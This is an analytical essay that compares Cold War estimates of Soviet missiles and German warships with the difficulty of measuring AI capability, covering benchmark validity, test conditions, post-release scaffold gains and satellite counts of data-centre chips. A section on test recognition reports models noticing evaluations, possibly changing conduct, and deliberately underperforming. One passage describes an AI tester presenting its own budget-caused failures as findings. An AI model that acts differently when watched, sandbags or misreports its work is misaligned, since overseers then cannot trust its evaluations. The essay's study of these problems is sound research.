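The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter found that US defense secretaries had usually underestimated future Soviet deployments. His essay *Racing Forward? Or Ambling Back?* (1976), reprinted in Zarate and Sokolski's *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009), compared 51 long-range forecasts the secretaries had given Congress between 1962 and 1972 with the numbers of ICBMs, submarine missiles and bombers the Soviet Union later deployed. Each forecast had a high and a low figure. The midpoint was above the true number only twice, and even the high figure reached the true number only nine times.

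The errors in the forecasts grew over time, though the forecasts could appear to improve. Wohlstetter imagines a forecaster who predicts every year that a rival will add 10 launchers, when the rival always adds 100. In the first year the forecast total is 10 and the actual total is 100, so the forecast is 10 percent of the actual figure. In the tenth year it is 910 against 1,000, or 91 percent. The forecast looks better only because launchers that were already visible make up most of the total. When Wohlstetter removed the ICBM silos that were already finished or under construction at the time of each forecast, the median prediction was about a third of what the Soviet Union went on to add.

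McNamara's private papers support part of this. In the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he expected 600 to 700 Soviet launchers in fiscal year 1968, more than the official intelligence estimate of 514 to 582.

Wohlstetter thought the embarrassment of the missile gap was one cause of the later underestimates. In January 1964 McNamara reminded Congress that past forecasts had been far too high and asked it to bear this in mind. The midpoint of the forecast for 1967 that came with this warning was 120 silos too low. A second cause was that many American officials believed Moscow wanted only enough missiles to destroy some American cities and would not try to catch up. They still believed this after the Soviet Union had started too many silos for it to be true.

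An article in The New York Review of Books disputed Wohlstetter's conclusion, arguing that over twenty years the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded the official worst case and that pessimists in Washington had treated worst cases as probable. Wohlstetter's essay has the better evidence on the number of launchers in the 1960s, because it tested a complete and clearly defined set of forecasts. But the set begins just after the missile gap, so it can't show that Americans usually underestimated the Soviet Union. It also covers only numbers. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) finds that in the 1970s the United States seriously overestimated what the Soviet ICBM force could do. Podvig describes a fear that from the early 1980s Soviet missiles would be able to hit American silos, and that Moscow could exploit this to expand its influence without attacking. By then both governments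 had a treaty based on counting launchers, but an accurate count had not settled how capable the missiles were.

These cases only partly support the claim that opacity produces worst-case planning. American officials were uncertain about how many missiles the Soviets would build in both 1960 and 1965, but they greatly overestimated the number in 1960 and greatly underestimated it in 1965. The estimates differed mostly because of what Americans believed the Soviet leaders wanted. The British in 1909 also interpreted Germany's early warship contracts according to what they suspected about German aims. When officials could not see a rival's strength, they estimated it from what they believed about its intentions, and those beliefs could be too trusting as well as too fearful.

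A high estimate does not always speed up a race. Wohlstetter points out that McNamara opposed a large missile defence mainly because the Soviet Union could overwhelm it, so a bigger expected threat made the defence seem more pointless. Wohlstetter also notes that American spending on strategic forces, adjusted for inflation, was more than four times as high in fiscal year 1952 as in 1976. That counts against any theory of an endless upward spiral, but it doesn't show that the missile gap had no effect on what the United States bought in the early 1960s.

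### Motive and belief

Some of the people who raised these alarms stood to gain from them. H. H. Mulliner, who managed a British gun factory, warned the Admiralty about Krupp in 1906 and again in 1908. The Admiralty saw the conflict of interest at once, and a senior officer asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". His warnings mostly repeated what the attachés had already reported. Dawson's firm would also profit from a larger navy, and the Admiralty seems to have trusted him largely because of his naval background. But Tirpitz's admission confirmed the central point of Dawson's report from Danzig.

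The Admiralty wanted more ships, and the historian Nicholas Lambert has argued that it exploited public fear of Germany to get them. Seligmann makes a good case that its leaders believed what they said. McKenna came from the Treasury with a reputation for cutting military budgets, yet he risked his career by demanding eight ships. One of the navy's senior admirals gave the same figures, 17 and possibly 21, in a private letter to a fellow officer who did not need persuading. In 1913, long after the scare, an internal intelligence document still treated the early contracts as fact. This is strong evidence that the Admiralty's leaders were sincere, but weaker evidence that their judgement was good, because people can sincerely believe what suits their department.

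The missile gap is a better test, because the American agencies shared their evidence. The Air Force, which would operate the American ICBMs, often dissented with higher estimates, and the Army often dissented with lower ones. Their disagreements should have followed no such pattern if only the evidence had mattered. In the 1960 estimate, the Air Force foresaw 880 Soviet launchers by mid-1964. It argued that Soviet leaders would not be content with deterring an attack and would aim for "decisive military superiority", so even this dispute was largely about intentions.

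Politicians had their own motives. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the charge that the government had let the country fall behind. Day shows that Kennedy received a CIA briefing on Soviet missiles that July, so ignorance of the intelligence does not excuse what he said afterwards. But Day adds that the intelligence was still uncertain enough that Kennedy could legitimately side with the Air Force.

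Wohlstetter found that the Air Force's figures came down year by year towards the official consensus, whereas budgets alone should have kept them high through the 1960s. Even the Air Force's high figures for the later years fell below the true numbers. In the autumn of 1967 the Air Force accepted the consensus forecast on launchers, just after the Soviet Union had added 380 silos in a single year.

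## Why tests of AI capability give uncertain answers

In 1960 American analysts knew roughly what one Soviet missile could do but much less about how many there were. With AI, even the capability of a single model is uncertain. Anyone can use a released model, including a rival's engineers, but they can still disagree about how capable it is.

One reason is that "capability" can mean four different things. Suppose a navy wants a model to plan ship repairs. The model might score 60 percent on a written exam in marine engineering, but 85 percent with the repair manuals, a calculator and several hours of computing. Researchers call it elicitation when they get a model to show what it can do through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. A latent capability is an ability that the model already has in its weights but has not yet shown in tests or use. In a real dockyard, where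 records are incomplete and plans change during the day, officers might have to redo a third of the model's work. Even perfect plans would not get more ships to sea if the yard had run out of spare parts.

A rival government cares most about the ships at sea, but most published figures are exam scores.

### How a test produces a score

Two careful teams can test the same model and get different scores because testing involves many choices. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) discusses one such choice in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics word problems. Its makers wanted to measure multi-step reasoning, but they marked an answer right only if it exactly matched the stored one. A model that reasoned well but made arithmetic mistakes would have failed, so they gave their model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would have preferred a rule about calculators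 built into the test, since otherwise one team may allow a calculator and another may not.

Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also change a model's answers. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a special format, so a correct answer can be marked wrong because of its format.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. Each extra attempt raises the chance of at least one success, just as each extra spot check under New START raised the chance of exposing cheating. A model that succeeds one time in ten would score about 10 percent with one attempt per question and about 65 percent if the tester counted the best of ten. Either figure can be reported honestly, but the higher one is useful only if somebody can pick out the right answer from the ten. This is easy when the answers are programs that either run or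 crash, but hard when they are battle plans.

Test scores also depend on computation, because many models do better when they can write out long reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads an index of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, with a score of 65. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that the model needed an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task and produced almost four times as much text as the median competitor. More time does not guarantee a better result, though. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model of that name scored 72.6 percent on a test of computer use at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes.

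The naval powers of 1922 had a similar problem, because a ship's weight varied with the fuel it carried. They solved it by agreeing on a standard displacement, which excluded fuel. AI developers have not agreed on standard conditions for testing.

The last choice in designing a test is how to grade the answers. Exact matching, which 81 percent of the reviewed benchmarks used at least in part, works for a number but not for a legal brief. People can grade a brief, but slowly. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes a comparison in which experts graded work by AI and by other experts without knowing which was which. Grading took about an hour per question. The humans won narrowly, mostly because the AI formatted results badly or did not follow instructions exactly, so a grader who cared less about layout might have picked a different winner.

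Even after all these choices are made, chance still affects the score. If a model's true success rate is 50 percent and the test has 200 independent questions, the score will usually fall between 43 and 57 percent. Only 16 percent of the reviewed benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models.

### Whether benchmarks measure what their makers say

A test can give a precise score and still measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues studied construct validity, the psychologists' term for how far a test result is evidence about the ability the test is supposed to measure. They began with 46,114 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model cut them further to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected 445 articles, each presenting a benchmark, and answered the same list of questions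 about each one.

About 78 percent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12 percent took all their questions from easily available data, and another 27 percent did so in part. For example, an exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a high mark on it is weak evidence that a model can handle harder numbers. Only 53 percent of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

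Contamination also makes test results uncertain. If a model's training data included the questions or similar ones, the model may be remembering answers rather than reasoning. Models did significantly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K, and Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason.

Testers can check whether a model is just repeating what people have written. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an experiment by the research group Epoch AI with *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game released nearly a decade ago. Models have already learned a lot about the game, so the researchers also tried the sequel, which came out this year. GPT-6 Astra won 17 percent of its runs at the original's hardest setting and 35 percent at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but Astra was clearly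 not just repeating what people had written about the old game.

Rendall and colleagues cite the Bean review to support their claim that assessments of AI are often wrong, but it better supports the weaker claim that the assessments often lack rigour. The reviewers looked at how people built the benchmarks. They did not compare scores with performance at work, and a test with a vague definition might still rank models correctly. The reviewers' judgements were also only moderately consistent. On 46 articles that two people assessed, their agreement was 0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

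Epoch's more recent checks are not much more encouraging. In its October 2026 round, it verified one of eight benchmarks, called three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

### Level on an index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch also gave both models tasks from its own office, and on these GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2 (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task.

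The index mostly measures how well a model does on a wide range of easily graded problems. The office tasks were closer to a trial week at a job. The October round had 11 tasks, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning research. Each model got its own workspace and about the same background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

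Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, suggest why the two kinds of measure give different results. Benchmark makers often want to distinguish this year's models from last year's, and don't compare either with people. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmarks.

The October results make the index look like an even weaker guide to office work. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 169 to 166 on the index that month, but both scored 65 percent on office work. A month later, a tie on the index came with a large gap in office work scores. OpenAI's newer model also scored the same 65 percent as its predecessor, although its index score was about five points higher. The October and November rounds may not be strictly comparable, so this could be partly due to differences in tasks or grading.

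A score of 65 percent means that the output met 65 percent of the items on the graders' checklist, which is different from doing two-thirds of the job because some items are much easier than others. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Hong and colleagues note that a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks. But they had already dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the average leaves out something that models do well.

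The 17-point gap is also imprecise, because it comes from only 11 tasks. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to more than 30 points.

A different set of tasks can even reverse the order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though it was poor at software engineering. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had shown a similar weakness. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives it a record 170 on a mathematics version of Epoch's index but only 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A government that fears cyberattack and one that fears falling behind in drug discovery could reasonably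 disagree about which of the same two models is the greater threat.

Tests can reliably show large gains in capability. In six months the best models went from struggling to beat *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 percent of their runs at its basic difficulty, and differences in grading could not explain an improvement that large. A rival can tell roughly how capable the models are and whether they are improving, but it has much more trouble telling which of two leading models is ahead, or by how much. This opacity is therefore most serious if a narrow lead would be worth a great deal.

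### From good work to power

Even a perfect measure of a model's work would not show how strong its owner is. Rendall and colleagues mention the sceptics' point that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production before they change anything. Marshall's complaint about tables of forces also applies, because a model's military value depends on the opponent and the place.

Armies also do a great deal of work that can't be done at a computer, such as handling physical objects and dealing with people. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 "almost" an AGI, but on a definition limited to intellectual tasks that a person can do at a computer. That definition excludes both kinds of work, along with most actual jobs.

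Small errors in measuring a model can become large errors in judging what it is worth. Hong and colleagues expect the economic effect to come when a model meets the full standard for a task, since only then can people hand the task over. Suppose a job has ten steps, the model gets each step right with probability q, and one mistake ruins the whole. The chance of success is

q¹⁰

which is about 35 percent if q is 0.90 and about 90 percent if q is 0.99. A rival that had narrowed q down to this range would have learned a lot about the model and still wouldn't know whether it could do the job alone. Real jobs are usually more forgiving, since people can check the work halfway through. But for any task where nobody can check, the rival's estimate of power will be much shakier than its estimate of skill.

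### When a model recognises a test

All of these measures assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use, an assumption that has become harder to defend. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 report from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that in 96 percent of the runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being evaluated.

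A model can notice a test and still behave normally, so the 96 percent does not measure how often results were distorted. Anthropic's own checks come closer to measuring this. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company's graders linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do in 43 percent of automated behaviour audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the company says little about the direction or size of the effect. These audits concern conduct more than skill, but a model that changes its conduct when tested might also change its effort.

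Chinese developers have the same problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

### What the developer does not know either

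In 1960 the Soviet leaders knew how many missiles they had. Only the Americans were unsure, and a truthful Soviet list would have ended their doubt. Before the Battle of Jutland, by contrast, even Britain did not know about the weakness of its own battlecruisers.

An AI developer and its rival both have to guess what a model could do with better elicitation, how well a test score predicts useful work, and whether the model behaved differently because it detected the test. Only the rival has to guess what unreleased models exist, how many attempts a published score took, and what the developer found in its private tests.

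If the two kinds of error are independent, they combine as

R² = S² + P²

where R is the spread of the rival's estimate, S is the spread that the developer faces too, and P is what secrecy adds. Suppose S is 20 points and P is 10. The rival's spread is then about 22, and if the developer told it everything, the spread would fall only to 20. If S were 2 and P were 10, full disclosure would remove four-fifths of the doubt. Nobody has good figures for S and P, and they surely differ between a chess problem and a military campaign. But people who hope that openness will calm a rivalry are assuming that P is the larger.

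When a model's weights are open, the rival has the same file as the developer and can test it as much as it likes. P is then close to zero, and the two sides share nearly all the uncertainty that remains. The rival might even find abilities that the developer missed.

An outsider needs the developer's help to study a closed model closely. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes research on more than 30 leading systems over two years, so a government can learn a good deal about models it did not build. But it may not be able to learn as much about a foreign rival's best model.

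### Whether a developer can bluff or reassure

A developer can exaggerate its strength without knowing how strong it really is, as long as it knows which results look impressive. It can publish the best of ten attempts, let the model use a huge amount of computation, or choose a benchmark on which its model happens to lead. A rival can check the claims by trying the model if it is on sale, but not if it is secret. The developer may also believe its own exaggerated claims, as the Admiralty's leaders appear to have believed their figures in 1909.

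It is easier to show that a model has a capability than to reassure a rival that it lacks one. If a model solves a new and difficult problem, it can solve that problem. If it fails, the testers learn only that they did not get it to succeed with the tools and budget they had. Like the photographs that showed no Soviet missile bases, a low score is stronger evidence if the search was thorough, but a rival usually can't confirm that it was. The rival may also suspect that the developer arranged the failure. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's findings, notes that models can sometimes do worse on purpose when told to.

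Tirpitz lost British trust by doing what he had denied, but an AI developer could lose a rival's trust even while being honest. The developer might say in good faith that its model cannot do something. If an outsider with better tools showed a year later that the model can, the rival would be unable to tell the developer's mistake from a lie.

The developer would be safer making promises about things it knows and controls. It can publish the conditions of its tests, or let the rival choose the questions. Even if it does not know how well a model would plan repairs, it can promise not to supply the model to the navy. The rival would then have to find out whether the developer was keeping that promise, which would require evidence about ships and contracts as much as about AI.

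## How AI models gain ability after release

A developer's accurate description of its model can become outdated within a few months, even if nobody releases a new model. Post-release growth means gains in what a model can do after its developer first makes it available. It happens in three ways, which people often conflate. Users may get more out of the same weights. The developer may change the weights but keep the same or nearly the same name. If the weights are open, somebody else may train them further.

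The Chinese company DeepSeek changed the weights of its R1 model in May 2025 and called the new version R1-0528. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 70 to 87.5 percent, which made the earlier score out of date. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3* attributes the gain to extra computation and better methods in post-training, the training that follows the main run. China Daily (2025) reports that the new version also used almost twice as many tokens (words or parts of words) per question, 23,000 instead of 12,000.

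A newer version of an AI model can be more capable than an earlier one with the same name. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on small company networks. It succeeded in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other, which no model had solved before.

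A company can improve a model that another company has released with open weights. DeepSeek further trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from its competitor Alibaba. Data Phoenix's *DeepSeek updates its R1 model and releases an efficient distilled 8B version* reports an improvement of about 10 percent on AIME. Alibaba's own tests could not have shown how good DeepSeek's version would be.

An AI model can gain ability after release through improvements to its scaffold, which *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) describes as the software around the model, including its tools, its prompts and the way it divides up a task. When the weights stay the same, a rival has no new model to notice, and an inspector who checked only whether the weights had changed would miss every such improvement.

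### What people change

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. People found early on that a model did better if they showed it a few solved examples or asked it to think step by step. Developers now train models to reason step by step without being asked, so there is less to gain from prompting. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had two Claude models try to fix 55 software faults over four rounds. Adding the previous attempt and its failed tests to the later prompts made no clear difference.

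Tools can supply abilities that a model's weights lack. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes Toolformer, a small model briefly trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. It beat GPT-3, which had about 20 times as much training compute, on questions of fact and arithmetic. Only part of such a gain is latent capability, because the calculator does the arithmetic and the weights only have to contain the ability to use it.

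A scaffold can combine tools with a method for using them. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) gave five models the same general-assistant questions under three scaffolds. One let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another made it write a plan first, and the third had the same model act as planner, actor and rater. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points, or 14 if runs spoiled by a software fault are included. It changed GPT-5.5's accuracy by only 6 points. The simplest scaffold also had a slightly different set of tools, which may explain some of the 28 points.

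Longer reasoning means more computation on the same question. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger token budgets than testers normally allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, increasing the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million raised scores by about 12 points on average. The newest model in that test was from March 2026, but EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro also scored better on a machine-learning benchmark with larger budgets.

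Some models stop improving on a task once they use as much computation on it as they used per task in training, while others keep improving well past that point. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, thinks the early reasoning models were of the first kind and that developers began to overcome the limit only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders mostly cannot tell which kind a model is because they do not know how much computation its developer used per task in training.

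When McFadyen and colleagues told a model whether each answer was correct, repeated attempts raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam by about 25 points. Without that feedback, the gain was about 9 points. Even the lower figure is based on lenient scoring, which counts a run as a success if any of its answers was right.

Teams of agents can divide a long job or try several approaches at once. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove, for a simple model of such teams, that when the best answer is chosen, the team reaches the level of its best member sooner but cannot exceed it. A majority vote can do better if the members make different mistakes. In the same study, most of the 30 agents failed on 23 of the 55 tasks, perhaps because they all came from the same family of models. In Starace's test, the planner, actor and rater beat the simplest scaffold on the harder questions with Anthropic's models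 but not with Google's or OpenAI's. Developers can also train models to work in teams, and Tillman expects this to bring further gains.

Further training changes a model's weights, and the model can write some of the training data itself. In one method that Davidson and colleagues describe, a model writes programming puzzles and solutions, a computer throws out the solutions that fail, and the developer trains the model on the rest. The method took about 0.04 percent of the original training compute.

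### Compute-equivalent gain

A better score in mathematics is hard to compare with a better score in programming, so Davidson and colleagues converted both into training compute. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same result. To find it, one takes a model trained with compute C, adds the improvement and measures the new score. One then estimates C′, the training compute that a similar model would have needed to reach that score without the improvement. The gain is

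C′ / C

Toolformer's gain, for example, was at least 20 on the questions where it beat GPT-3. The 2023 review also estimated what each improvement cost.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
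| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Agent that gives sub-tasks to copies of itself | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. Even if a technique improves arithmetic as much as training with 20 times the compute, it is far less useful overall, because the extra compute would improve almost everything the model does.

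The table is now mostly of historical interest, but Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* made the same kind of calculation in August 2025. On a hard science test, OpenAI's o1 did as well as its predecessor GPT-4o would have done with roughly nine times the training compute. Other pairs of models and tests gave gains equivalent to multiplying training compute by between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Epoch had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from, so the range deserves more attention than the central estimate.

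Based on Claude models, Epoch thought that training a model to reason and letting it think for longer contributed about equally. If the two effects multiply to 10, each is a factor of about 3. After release, users can increase only the thinking time.

The gain from one method can also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) includes this in the definition. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a method with a gain of 1.1 times in a small run and 4 times in a very large one. A rival that measures a gain on a small model could therefore misjudge the gain on a large one.

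Training compute is probably the nearest thing AI has to a ship's tonnage. But GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute that Grok 4 did and performed about as well, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), though the two models came out only a month apart, Grok 4 first. A rival who knew only the two training figures would have expected Grok 4 to be well ahead.

### Gemini 3 Pro after seventeen days

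Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. It was tested on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of a pattern changing and has to work out the rule. The model solved 31 percent of the puzzles at a cost of $0.81 per puzzle.

A company called Poetiq then wrote a scaffold for it. Scaffolds of this type run a loop in which the model proposes a solution, checks it and uses the result to try again. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model solved 54 percent of the puzzles with Poetiq's scaffold, at about $31 per puzzle. According to IntuitionLabs, the verified result was announced on 5 December, 17 days after the model's release. At these prices, a set of 120 puzzles would cost about $100 without the scaffold and $3,700 with it.

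A rival who tested the model on release day would have underestimated it even after allowing for chance. With a score of 31 percent on 120 puzzles, the usual margin of error runs from about 23 to 39 percent, far below the later score of 54 percent. Testing the model on more puzzles would have narrowed that range, but it would still have centered on about the same low score. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a claim about capability that leaves out how the testers elicited it as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

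The ranking would have been misleading too. ARC Prize, which runs the test, listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6 percent, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Poetiq reported that the two models were about equally accurate with its scaffold, and that Opus cost about twice as much.

The forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) noted at the time that Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 percent on an older, easier version of the puzzles, while Deep Think, Google's version that uses more computation to reason, scored 87.5 percent. A rival could have guessed from this that more computation would also raise the score on the newer puzzles, but not by how much.

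AISI found a larger error in tests of hacking. It estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one model's estimate rose sixfold, from about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. In earlier tests with the 50-million limit, described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At those prices, the larger budget would have added a few dollars per task.

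For the best models, the same change of budget raised the figure from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours. The larger budget also made progress over the past year look about 60 percent faster, so a rival using the smaller budget would have underestimated both the models' current ability and their rate of improvement.

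Growth after release makes a model's ability opaque when the gains vary between models. If every model gained exactly 12 points in its first year, a rival could add 12 to the release-day score. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, the average gain from the larger budget was 11.9 points, give or take about 10. A rival who added 12 would be right on average but could still be about 10 points off for any particular model.

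### Refits and extra warheads

Ships also became stronger after they entered service. Between 1934 and 1937 Britain rebuilt the battleship *Warspite* and increased the range of its main guns by about a third. A list of the fleet would still have shown one battleship with eight 15-inch guns. But the ship could not fight during the work, and it looked quite different afterward. A foreign attaché could have seen that it had been refitted without knowing the new range of its guns.

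Extra warheads on a missile are closer to the AI case, since crews can add them quickly and out of sight. A rival can still estimate how many would fit, because a missile can lift only so much and its owner has to test it in flight. The warhead numbers attributed to missiles under START relied on such tests. A government planning for the worst case therefore had a definite figure to use.

No figure exists for an AI model's maximum capability. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that unchanged weights have some ceiling, however good the scaffold becomes, but they offer no way to calculate it. Worst-case reasoning about a model's latent capability has no clear limit, and two honest analysts could reach very different estimates.

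AI improvements also spread faster. Poetiq's scaffold was ready within 17 days, took no model out of service, and would work with every copy of Gemini 3 Pro at once. The public learned of it because Poetiq published the code and submitted it for testing. An army that wrote a similar scaffold for its own use would have no reason to publish it or submit it for testing.

### Where the gains run out

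Models gain almost nothing on some tasks. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, scores rose by 0.3 points. Scores on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose by the same amount when the budget went from 16 million tokens to 30 million, though the usual budget for that benchmark was already large. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

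AISI thinks extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little where feedback is weak. If that is right, release-day estimates of ability are least reliable for hacking and writing software, and more reliable for tasks such as drawing up a battle plan.

A gain on one task may not carry over to others. Chollet and colleagues say that each scaffold of this kind they have seen suits only one field. Poetiq later reached 75 percent on the puzzles with GPT-5.2, and The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* records the objection that the method may not transfer. The puzzle scores don't show that Gemini 3 Pro became much better at everything in 17 days.

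Longer reasoning also brings diminishing returns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* argues that training compute still limits what longer reasoning can achieve. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million, a budget 25 times as large. At that rate, another 25 points would need 1.25 billion tokens, or very roughly $250 per attempt at AISI's average cost. A government could easily pay this for one important task but not for every routine question.

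The supply of chips also limits how widely a scaffold can be used. Without the scaffold, $31 would have paid for Gemini 3 Pro to attempt 38 different puzzles and solve about 12. With it, the same money paid for one attempt with a 54 percent chance of success. The scaffold was therefore worth using only on puzzles that mattered and that the plain model could not solve. A country with more chips can use such scaffolds on more of its problems. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage over China in AI computation at about nine to one, so the United States should be able to get more out of the same discovery.

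When a model's weights are public, rival states can both look for ways to improve it, and both can use any published method. Published methods therefore change their relative strength little, unless one state has more chips. Secret discoveries remain a problem. One state could learn how to make the model hack far better, while the other, with the same weights, could judge the model's ability only from its own weaker test results.

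## What states can observe of each other's AI development

American companies sell access to their best released AI models, Chinese companies publish the weights of some of theirs, and researchers in both countries describe many of their methods in papers. A government can therefore test a rival's product in its own laboratory without a treaty or the owner's consent. By contrast, the Soviet Union in 1960 did not sell its intercontinental missiles abroad or let foreigners copy their blueprints.

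The data centres behind AI models are also hard to overlook. They fit the criteria that make weapons countable fairly well, since they are separate, large, slow to build and stationary. There is a serious case that AI is one of the easier strategic technologies to watch.

### Counting chips from above

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and data centres' cooling equipment sits on roofs or beside the buildings, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI says the massive chillers of large data centres are hard to hide, and uses them to estimate how much computing goes on inside.

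Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, applied the method to a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. They went through these steps:

1. They bought satellite images, which showed three groups of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern group had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips, so they left it out.
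2. From the type, size and number of cooling units on the four finished buildings that remained, they estimated that the computing equipment inside could draw 286 megawatts.
3. They looked for signs of use, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and the coloured ghosts that moving fans leave in an image. They concluded that three of the buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capacity in operation at 170 megawatts.
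4. They used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were inside, assuming a lag of four months between sale and use. This gave about 105,000 of the Ascend 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B.
5. They converted the chips into "H100-equivalents", a unit based on an Nvidia chip from 2023. A 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100.

The newer chips therefore contribute

105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000

and the older ones bring the total to about 81,000. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the top of the range is almost four times the bottom. Part of the doubt comes from the cooling model. Epoch's researchers told TechSpot that an estimate of capacity can vary by a factor of two depending on how fast the fans turn. The mix of chips is an inference too, because nobody outside Huawei has looked in the racks.

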